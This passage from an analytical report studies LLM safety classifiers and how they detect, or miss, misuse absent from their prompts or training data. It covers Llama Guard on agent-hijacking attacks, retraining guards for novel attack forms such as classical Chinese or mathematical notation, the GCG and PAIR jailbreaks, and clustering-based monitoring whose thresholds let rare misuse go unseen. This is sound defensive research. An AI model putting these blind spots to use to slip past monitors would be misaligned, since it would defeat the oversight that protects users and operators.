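The operator would need a higher threshold for each run to bring the overall false-alarm rate back down. Comparing one prompt with several is therefore fair only if their overall false-alarm rates match. The number of runs also grows quickly. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the software for ShieldGemma 2, an image version of ShieldGemma, creates a prompt for every combination of image and policy, so ten images and six policies require 60 prompts.

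### The closest results to a direct test

Researchers do not seem to have published a direct test of whether naming expected threats reduces detection of unlisted ones. Such a test would run a safety classifier on the same content twice, once with a prompt that names one threat and once with only a general instruction, then compare its detection of named and unlisted harms at equal false-alarm rates.

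*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) has the closest comparison of detection at similar false-alarm rates. Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of a curated set of violations with a false-alarm rate of 9%. It caught only 54% of the attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of hidden instructions meant to hijack software agents, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. These figures imply a d′ of about 2.4 for the curated violations and 1.4 for the hijacking attempts, so a threshold shift can't explain the gap.

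Llama Guard's categories cover harmful content but not hijacked agents, so the attacks are unlisted, but they probably also differ from the guard's training data. Because the experiment used the same prompt throughout, it doesn't show whether adding a rule against hijacking would have helped or would have reduced the detection of other harm.

*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) reports good results from prompts that list types of attack. With such a prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite caught 87% of attacks with a precision of 82%. The specialised guard gpt-oss-safeguard caught 74% with a precision of 89%. The study attributes the results to the carefully written prompts, but it compares two different models, so the effect of the list can't be separated from the effect of the model. A lower threshold for flagging attacks could also partly explain the higher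 recall and lower precision.

Examples in a prompt might also narrow what a classifier detects. If every "unsafe" example is a phishing message, the classifier may flag only phishing, or associate "unsafe" with links and urgent deadlines. There seems to be no direct test of this either. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Attacks With Residual Stream Activation Analysis* (2024), researchers trained classifiers on language models' internal activity without showing them one type of attack. The classifiers tended to mistake that type for harmless prompts. But training changes a classifier's parameters and examples in a prompt don't, so one-sided examples in a prompt could have a much weaker effect.

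### Catch-all categories

An operator can try to catch unlisted threats by adding a line such as "or any other serious harm" to the list. IBM's guard models, described in *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024), offer something similar in that an operator can ask about a specific risk, such as violence, or about an umbrella category called "harm". For part of the training data, annotators labelled content as unsafe if it fell into one of six listed categories or was "unsafe by common-sense".

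A catch-all category needs a clear definition. The same annotators also had an "Other" category for content that fitted nowhere else, and its example was a question about the weather in New York. A classifier trained to recognise "Other" would learn a mixture of unlisted harm and ordinary conversation. The umbrella category avoids this problem because its label depends on whether the content is harmful.

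*Aegis2.0* (2025) uses an "Other" label to find risks missing from its taxonomy. Annotators who chose it had to select a potentially unsafe category from outside the taxonomy or describe the hazard in their own words. An operator can review these descriptions to see which rules to add, but only after someone has noticed the harm.

A catch-all can also increase false alarms. In one of ProGuard's published examples, the prompt lists no categories and lets the model suggest its own. The user asks about a picture of dogs and a rusty cage, and wants to know what unethical confinement practices the cage might imply. ProGuard flags the request as "Animal Cruelty", although it sounds more like concern for the dogs than a wish to harm them. In the human search experiments, people missed broadly defined targets more often than specific ones, so a vague catch-all at the end of a prompt may also miss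 some threats that a specific rule would catch.

### When does a list do more harm than good?

Suppose that naming threats raises the detection of listed misuse by g percentage points and lowers the detection of unlisted misuse by l points, while the false-alarm rate stays the same. If u is the share of misuse that is unlisted, then:

change in total detection = (1 − u) × g − u × l

The gain and the loss cancel out when:

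u = g / (g + l)

If the list raises detection of listed misuse by 10 percentage points and lowers detection of unlisted misuse by 20, it lowers total detection when more than a third of misuse is unlisted (10/(10 + 20)). The table shows the effect on 1,000 harmful messages.

| Unlisted messages | Extra listed messages caught | Extra unlisted messages missed | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 20 | +70 |
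| 333 | 67 | 67 | 0 |
| 500 | 50 | 100 | −50 |

This calculation treats every miss as equally bad. If missing an unlisted message does s times as much damage as missing a listed one, the break-even share becomes:

u = g / (g + s × l)

With the same gain and loss, the break-even share falls from 33% to 9% if unlisted threats are five times as severe as listed ones, and rises to 71% if they are only a fifth as severe. An operator who lists the most dangerous kinds of misuse can therefore accept a larger loss on the rest than one who lists only the most common kinds.

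The share of misuse that is unlisted is hard to estimate, because a classifier's records will understate it if the classifier misses a larger fraction of unlisted misuse than of listed misuse. Suppose that a third of misuse is unlisted and the classifier catches 40% of it, compared with 80% of listed misuse. Only 20% of the misuse it catches will be unlisted. Human reviewers could get a better estimate by checking a random sample of all messages, including those the classifier passed. The unlisted share may also rise over time if attackers learn what is on the list and switch to misuse that isn't.

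### An experiment to measure the trade-off

A paired experiment could measure both g and l by having one classifier judge the same messages under several prompts. In the table, X stands for the named threat.

| Prompt | Instruction |
|---|---|
| General | Flag anything harmful |
| Control | Flag anything harmful, plus an irrelevant sentence |
| Notice | Flag anything harmful, plus a sentence saying that X is common this week |
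| Exclusive list | Flag X and nothing else |
| Catch-all | Flag X and any other serious harm |

The control sentence should be about as long as the notice, so that a difference in detection reflects the named threat and not the extra length. A prompt with no policy would be a poor baseline because the models Li and colleagues tested labeled almost everything safe when given no policy.

*BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark of systems that supervise language models, would be a good source of threats. Its 11 categories include cyberattacks, self-harm and privacy violations. Its developers rejected several earlier taxonomies as too detailed, incomplete or unbalanced. Some had multiple entries for cyberattacks but put assault, drug offences and harassment in a single category.

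The prompt should name each category in turn. Every harmful message would then count as listed when the prompt names its category and as unlisted when it names another, so differences in difficulty between categories would not bias the comparison. The harmless messages should include some that resemble each threat.

Where the classifier provides a score, the researchers should set a separate threshold for each prompt so that the false-alarm rate is always 5%. They should choose these thresholds on one set of harmless messages and check them on another. The change in detection between the control and each of the last three prompts would then give g for listed harm and l for unlisted harm. Results at the default threshold would also be useful, because many operators use judges that return only a word.

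The pattern of results would help to identify the cause:

- If the classifier is obeying the list, it should miss more unlisted harm with the exclusive list and recover much of the loss with the catch-all.
- If naming a threat draws attention away from others, the notice should also reduce the detection of unlisted harm, even at equal false-alarm rates.
- If the classifier only forces new harm into listed categories, its safety verdicts should stay the same while its category names become less accurate. The researchers would need to record the two separately to see this.

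The experiment doesn't need to be very large. If a notice changes 10% of the verdicts on unlisted harm and lowers detection by a net 5 percentage points, about 310 harmful messages would give an 80% chance of finding that loss at the 5% significance level. Thirty messages from each category would therefore be enough for an overall estimate, but not for separate conclusions about each category.

The test would use 35 prompts: the general prompt, the control prompt, and three kinds of prompt for each of the 11 threats that name that threat. Running each prompt three times on 330 harmful messages and 1,000 harmless ones would require about 140,000 verdicts. A small guard model that takes 90 milliseconds per verdict could finish in about three and a half hours.

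## How well do classifiers catch kinds of misuse absent from their training data?

What a classifier detects depends on its training as well as its prompt. If a threat was absent from the training data, describing it in the prompt can sometimes help, as short explanations helped LLM judges with new slang, but someone has to notice the threat first.

### Known attacks and anomalies

Computer security specialists have faced this problem for decades. Their intrusion detection systems monitor network traffic in two main ways. Signature-based detection compares traffic with patterns from known attacks. Anomaly-based detection models normal traffic and flags anything that departs from it.

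As Cruz, Coleman and colleagues explain in *Open Set Intrusion Recognition for Fine-Grained Attack Categorization* (2017), signatures can identify which attack is under way but generally miss new types. Anomaly detection can catch new types, but it raises many false alarms because unusual traffic is often harmless, such as when a system has been reconfigured.

A guard model is closer to a signature-based detector, since it learns from labelled examples of known misuse. Like an ordinary classifier, it also divides all possible inputs among the classes it was trained on, so it assigns even an input far from all the training examples to one of them, sometimes with high confidence. Cruz and colleagues point out that having only two classes, malicious and benign, doesn't avoid this problem.

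They recommend adding a third answer, "unknown", for inputs that lie far from the training data. A security expert then examines these inputs and labels them for the next round of training. In their experiment, they compared a standard classifier with one whose confidence falls towards zero as an input gets further from the training examples. The test data included attacks that were absent from training, and Cruz and colleagues varied the weight w that these attacks carried in the overall score:

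overall accuracy = (1 − w) × accuracy on known types + w × accuracy on unseen types

The standard classifier did slightly better when unseen types didn't count toward the score, but the classifier that could answer "unknown" did better once they made up about 7% of it. The dataset dates from 1999, and Cruz and colleagues present the result as a check on the theory, not as evidence about modern networks.

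### More known attacks don't always help

In *Detecting Novel Application Layer Cybervariants using Supervised Learning* (2022), van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues tested whether training a classifier on a wider range of known attacks helps it detect unseen ones. They used two public datasets of traffic to web servers, from 2017 and 2018, and four standard types of classifier.

For each attack, they trained the classifiers on harmless traffic plus each combination of the other attacks of the same general kind, then tested them on the omitted attack. The table shows some results for denial-of-service attacks, which overload a server so that legitimate users can't reach it. Each score is the highest among the four classifiers.

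| Attack (dataset) | F1 after training on it | Highest F1 when unseen | Training attacks that gave this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOIC (2017) | 1.00 | 1.00 | Hulk |
| GoldenEye (2017) | 1.00 | 0.82 | Hulk |
| Slowloris (2017) | 1.00 | 0.88 | Four others |
| Botnet (2017) | 1.00 | 0.46 | Hulk, LOIC and Slowloris |
| SlowHTTPTest (2017) | 1.00 | 0.40 | Hulk and Slowloris |
| Botnet (2018) | 1.00 | 0.00 | None worked |

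Training on a single known attack, Hulk, gave the best results for two of the unseen attacks, and adding more known attacks didn't improve those results. Training on a wider variety of attacks did help classifiers detect Slowloris. These results overstate how well the classifiers would work in practice, because van de Bijl and colleagues chose the best combination of training attacks after seeing the test scores. A defender facing a new attack would not know which combination to use.

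Detection also does not carry over equally in both directions. A classifier trained on attack A may detect attack B even if one trained on B misses A. One type of classifier even detected brute-force attacks better after training on a different web attack (F1 of 0.97) than after training on brute-force attacks (0.57). Training on a named attack also doesn't guarantee that a classifier will detect later versions of it. Classifiers trained on the 2017 denial-of-service attacks missed most of the 2018 ones, including attacks with the same names.

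These classifiers used 103 features of network traffic, such as the length of a web address. A guard model may generalise better because it starts from a language model that has already learned much about the world. But the experiment is a reason to test guard models on unseen threats directly rather than assume that a longer list of training categories will cover them.

### New forms and new subjects

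Misuse can be new to a classifier in its form or its subject. A request for bomb-making instructions written in classical Chinese puts a familiar subject in an unfamiliar form. The subject is new when someone sends a plainly worded request for betting advice to a guard that wasn't trained to treat gambling as harmful. Young's newly written prompts mixed the two kinds, which makes it harder to tell why guards did worse on them.

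*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard with 1.7 billion parameters that handles new forms and new subjects separately. Software around the guard monitors live traffic and helps retrain it when a new threat gets through. The security company Sangfor has used the guard in its products since April 2026.

The table shows how the original guard handled one threat of each type, and how a later version handled the same threat after training on it. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

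| Threat | Guard | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling help (new subject) | Original | 42.6% | 17.8% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Gambling help (new subject) | Retrained | 98.9% | 1.5% | 4.5 | −0.1 |
| Role-play (new form) | Original | 97.4% | 66.9% | 1.5 | −1.2 |
| Role-play (new form) | Retrained | 97.7% | 1.7% | 4.1 | 0.1 |

The original guard passed most requests for gambling help, but it flagged nearly all the harmful role-play and two thirds of the harmless role-play. Retraining made it better at telling harmful from harmless content in both cases. An unseen threat can therefore cause either misses or false alarms, but two threats are too few to show that new subjects usually cause misses and new forms usually cause false alarms.

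New attack forms and new subjects also need different methods of discovery. Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection of new attack forms unreliable, so Sangfor's security team collects them from customer feedback, internal testing, research papers and online forums. The team learns of new subjects mainly from customer reports. For example, one bank noticed that requests for gambling help were getting through.

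A detector that looks for unusual wording is of little use against a new subject described in ordinary language. Ming and colleagues compared their system with AdaptiveGuard, which retrains itself when an anomaly detector finds unusual prompts. The detector responded to four of their six new threats but missed two kinds of misinformation because their wording was ordinary, so AdaptiveGuard never retrained on them.

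### Scoring how unfamiliar a conversation is

To find new subjects that no customer has reported, Sangfor's system measures how far each conversation is from the training data in meaning. An embedding model converts the conversation into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a direction in space. Conversations with similar meanings point in similar directions. The system finds the 10 closest training examples and averages their distances:

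novelty score of x = (1/10) × Σ [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))]

Here φ(x) is the direction for the new conversation, φ(x′) is the direction for one of the 10 examples, and cos is their similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way. If the average similarity is 0.8, the novelty score is 0.2.

To set the cut-off, Ming and colleagues calculate the same score for every training example by comparing it with the rest of the training data, then take the 99th percentile. The system recalculates the cut-off after each round of training, and a subject that the guard has learned should no longer count as novel.

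If ordinary traffic resembles the training data, about 10,000 of every million conversations will score above the cut-off. To reduce the reading, the system groups similar ones into clusters and sends reviewers only the clusters with at least 30 conversations. Ten thousand conversations can form at most 333 such clusters. The reviewers then decide whether each cluster is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what customers talk about, or noise.

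The 1% figure is probably too low. Sangfor's security team made most of the original training data to meet customers' requirements, so the data may not closely resemble everyday traffic. If 5% of a million conversations scored above the cut-off, there would be 50,000 to cluster and up to 1,666 clusters.

The minimum cluster size also hides rare misuse. Suppose a new scam appears in 100 of a million conversations, and a fifth of these score above the cut-off. Those 20 conversations would be too few to meet the minimum cluster size of 30, so reviewers would never see them.

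Like other anomaly scores, this one measures how unusual a conversation is, not how harmful, so it could miss a new harm that resembles familiar material. One of the new threats was false claims about which country a territory belongs to, often inside a trivial question, and one published example is about hot pot. If the training data contained many questions about food, that conversation might not look novel.

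The reported results start from threats that Sangfor's staff had already confirmed, so they measure how well the system learns a known threat. They don't measure how often the novelty score finds a threat that everybody had missed.

### Does learning one new threat help with the next?

Once staff have confirmed a threat and supplied at least 30 examples, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful. For a new form, such as requests written in classical Chinese, the models derive rewriting rules from the examples and apply them to both harmless requests and requests from ten categories of harm. For a new subject, such as gambling, they imitate the harmful examples and write harmless ones on the same topic, such as advice on avoiding gambling. Because harmful and harmless examples share a form or subject, the guard can't get the right answer just by recognising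 classical Chinese or the word "casino".

The system keeps all the examples that the current guard misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, but only some of the easy ones. Dropping all the easy examples made the guard worse. For gambling, the share of harmless requests it flagged rose from 1.5% to 8.8%.

Ming and colleagues tested every version of the guard on all six threats, including those it had not yet learned. The table lists the threats in the order the guard learned them.

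| Threat | F1, original guard | F1, just before training on it | F1, just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7% | 72.7% | 96.7% |
| False territorial claims | 21.6% | 24.6% | 99.0% |
| Misinformation about physical dangers | 61.0% | 70.0% | 99.2% |
| Gambling help | 52.4% | 60.0% | 98.6% |
| Role-play | 84.1% | 87.3% | 98.4% |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0% | 68.7% | 97.0% |

Training on other new threats raised F1 on the last five threats by an average of only 7 points, while training on the threat itself added another 36. After five rounds of retraining, the guard was still poor at recognising harmful requests in mathematical notation until it was trained on examples of them.

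The guard did generalise within each form. After training on Sangfor's examples of mathematical notation, its F1 rose from 77% to 92% on held-out attacks that the researchers had rebuilt from a published method.

Some of the comparisons with other guards are less convincing because Sangfor's categories follow the content rules of the place where it operates, and other developers may not have intended their guards to enforce those rules. For example, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of about 1% on false territorial claims, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard reached 21%.

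Each round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for Sangfor's earlier manual process. The system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in two months. It failed on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples are also weak in such languages. Ming and colleagues keep the human check at the start of each round because an attacker could otherwise feed the system misleading training material.

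### Uneven performance across subjects

Sangfor's experiments cover one small guard, whereas *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares 19. Its benchmark is built from more than 150 official policies, covering social media, finance, law, computer security and other domains, and pairs every harmful item with a harmless one on the same topic. The guards' performance varied widely between categories. On rules from Instagram, their average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for identity misrepresentation.

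Each category has about as many harmless items as harmful ones, so an imbalance between them can't explain this gap. Kang and colleagues suggest that some risks are underrepresented in the guards' development. That is plausible, but they didn't withhold any examples from the guards' training, so the benchmark can't show that missing examples caused the failures. Identity misrepresentation may be harder to recognise than hate speech, or it may fall outside the policy a guard normally applies.

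The table shows F1 for four of the guards.

| Guard | Social media messages | Finance | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 61.2% | 49.6% | 13.8% | 81.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 46.7% | 46.9% | 50.0% | 51.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 71.1% | 90.4% | 63.8% | 85.0% |
| WildGuard | 76.0% | 86.5% | 55.0% | 80.2% |

The smaller Llama Guard 3 has the most even scores and a higher average F1 than the larger one, but it did only about as well as flipping a coin for each item. It flagged about half of the harmful items in every domain, and its F1 and recall imply a precision of about 50%. Its scores are even because it could hardly distinguish harmful items from harmless ones in any domain, so they don't show that it had learned to deal with unfamiliar subjects. This weakens Kang and colleagues' conclusion that a small guard with comprehensive safety training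 may do better than a large one.

Later versions of Llama Guard cover more subjects. On the Instagram rules, average F1 rose from 0.294 for the first version to 0.605 for the fourth, and F1 for misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. F1 for hate speech peaked at 0.777 with the third version and fell to 0.734 with the fourth, so wider coverage may have slightly reduced accuracy on a common harm.

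### Roblox Guard on unfamiliar taxonomies

A guard can do well on a dataset it has never seen if the harms are familiar. The gaming platform Roblox trained a guard on three public datasets, keeping each one's original categories, and on examples that language models generated from Roblox's own policy. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports the guard's results on four outside benchmarks and on a test set that follows Roblox's policy. The prompt always contained the relevant taxonomy.

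| Test | F1, Roblox Guard | F1 without the generated examples | Highest F1 among six other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 79.1% | 74.8% | 75.7% |
| SafeRLHF | 69.9% | 64.5% | 68.7% |
| XSTest | 86.4% | 77.1% | 94.9% |
| HarmBench | 85.7% | No valid verdicts | 86.4% |
| Roblox's own test set | 79.6% | 20.3% | 66.3% |

Roblox Guard had the highest score on two of the four outside benchmarks and came close to the highest on HarmBench. Although the generated examples came from Roblox's policy, they also raised the guard's scores on the three outside benchmarks that allowed a comparison. This is evidence that training on a wider range of rules can help with unfamiliar material, but the benchmarks may not be very unfamiliar. They mostly cover conventional harms, and some of the researchers who built the SafeRLHF benchmark also built BeaverTails, one of the guard's training datasets.

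The guard's high score on Roblox's own test set appears to depend on training examples generated from Roblox's policy. When Nandwana and colleagues left those examples out, F1 fell to 20.3%. About 31% of the test items are harmful, so flagging everything would have given an F1 of 47%. Unless its flags were less accurate than chance, the guard trained without those examples caught only about 11% to 15% of the violations. Nandwana and colleagues nonetheless treat the high score as a sign that the guard adapts to new taxonomies without special training.

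That version's prompt listed Roblox's categories, which covered most of these threats, but listing them didn't make up for the missing training. Missing training may not explain all of the failure, since the same version could not produce any valid verdicts on HarmBench. The 66.3% score in the last row is from GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, which suggests that a more capable model can apply unfamiliar rules better without special training on them.

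### Unfamiliar attacks on familiar subjects

The best results on unseen threats come from a test in which only the form of the attack was new. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that works inside a chatbot instead of screening messages with a separate filter. It strengthens or weakens the output of 20% of the model's attention heads to make the model refuse harmful requests more often.

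The main experiment used only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts to train the defence. The harmful prompts were an equal mix of plain requests, attacks written by people, and attacks by GCG, a program that searches for strings of text that get past a model's safeguards. Five chatbots were then tested on these and six other types of attack. With the defence, they rejected 96.6% of the harmful prompts on average, compared with 71.2% without it.

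This average includes the attack types used in training, which made up a third of the test. Even if the chatbots rejected all of those, they rejected at least 94.9% of attacks of unfamiliar types. They still answered 97.7% of ordinary requests, so the defence didn't just make them refuse everything. The refusal rate on harmless prompts with alarming content rose only from 8.6% to 10.1%.

However, five of the six unfamiliar attacks, like GCG, use calculations from inside a model to search for effective text, so the defence may have learned general features of such text. The sixth, PAIR, differs more from GCG because it uses a language model to write and revise natural-sounding prompts.

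In another experiment, Obidov and colleagues trained a defence on plain harmful requests and harmless prompts, with no attacks. They then ran the attack methods GCG and PAIR directly against the defended chatbots, so the attacks could adapt to the defence. The chatbots rejected an average of 85.2% of these attacks, compared with 59.2% without the defence. Training on plain requests can therefore give considerable protection against attacks absent from the training data, at least in chatbots that already refuse many of them.

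None of this shows how the defence would deal with an unfamiliar subject. The defence makes a chatbot refuse disguised requests more reliably if it would usually refuse them when asked plainly. If a chatbot normally gives gambling advice, there is no refusal for the defence to strengthen.

### Writing training data from a list of harms

Developers can also try to imagine new threats before anyone uses them. For its Constitutional Classifiers (2025), Anthropic wrote a constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language that describes forbidden and permitted content. It used the constitution to generate training examples for classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies this method to a guard that anyone can download and extends it to a much longer list of harms.

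HaloGuard's constitution has 46 policies, 29 on harmful content and 17 on everyday harmless subjects, divided into 2,940 subcategories. A subcategory on arson, for example, lists words that arsonists and fire investigators both use, such as "accelerant", and names the legitimate uses that a guard is most likely to mistake for harm. A language model then writes a harmful request and a harmless one that share the topic and vocabulary but differ in intent.

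The developers also vary the form of the requests, which may be direct, hypothetical or part of a role-play, and may ask for an overview or step-by-step instructions. Other versions add known attack techniques or use one of 46 languages. The final dataset has about 1.26 million prompts, 35% of them harmful. Nearly half of all the prompts are harmless ones that closely resemble harmful ones, included to reduce false alarms.

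This method can cover an untried attack if the attack fits a subcategory already in the taxonomy. The developers acknowledge that the taxonomy's level of detail limits what the data covers. They include a general policy for other harmful content, but a language model generating examples for it will probably produce harms described in its own training data.

HaloGuard's smaller version, with 0.8 billion parameters, has an average F1 of 90.9% on seven public benchmarks, according to its developers. It missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. This is a strong result for such a small guard, but it provides little evidence about unseen threats, because the developers modeled the style of their generated examples on prompts from the training portions of public benchmarks, and the benchmarks mostly cover harms that the constitution lists. A better test would remove several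 whole policies from the constitution, retrain the guard, and measure how much of the omitted harm it still catches.

### Looking for misuse without a list

Anthropic's Clio looks for patterns in chatbot use without starting from a list of harms. A language model summarises each conversation, and software groups similar summaries into clusters. A language model then names the clusters and arranges them in a hierarchy that analysts can browse from broad subjects to narrow ones. If many people start using a chatbot for a new kind of scam, a cluster may appear even though no policy covers it.

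Sangfor's system clusters only the conversations that lie far from its training data, whereas Clio can also reveal misuse that resembles familiar material. But clustering by topic doesn't separate harmful uses from harmless ones. A cluster about online betting might contain both problem gamblers looking for help and people trying to cheat, and an analyst would have to tell them apart.

Clio also leaves out very small clusters to protect users' privacy, so an unusual request from one person will not appear as a cluster, even if it is more dangerous than thousands of common scams.

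Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. One click on an advertisement is harmless, but thousands from one account may be fraud. Anthropic looks for such patterns in its models' computer use with hierarchical summarisation, in which a language model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries. Reviewers can use the result to decide which accounts to examine.

Each stage of summarising can lose the details that reveal misuse. If somebody presents an attack as authorised security testing, the summary may repeat that description, and the next summary may shorten it to "software testing". The summarising model may also omit a harm that it wasn't trained to recognise. An operator could measure these losses by planting conversations about known but unlisted misuse among real ones and counting how many still appear in the final summaries.

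Both methods work on past conversations, so they can't block the first cases of a new threat. An operator can use their findings to decide what to add to a policy or to the next round of training.
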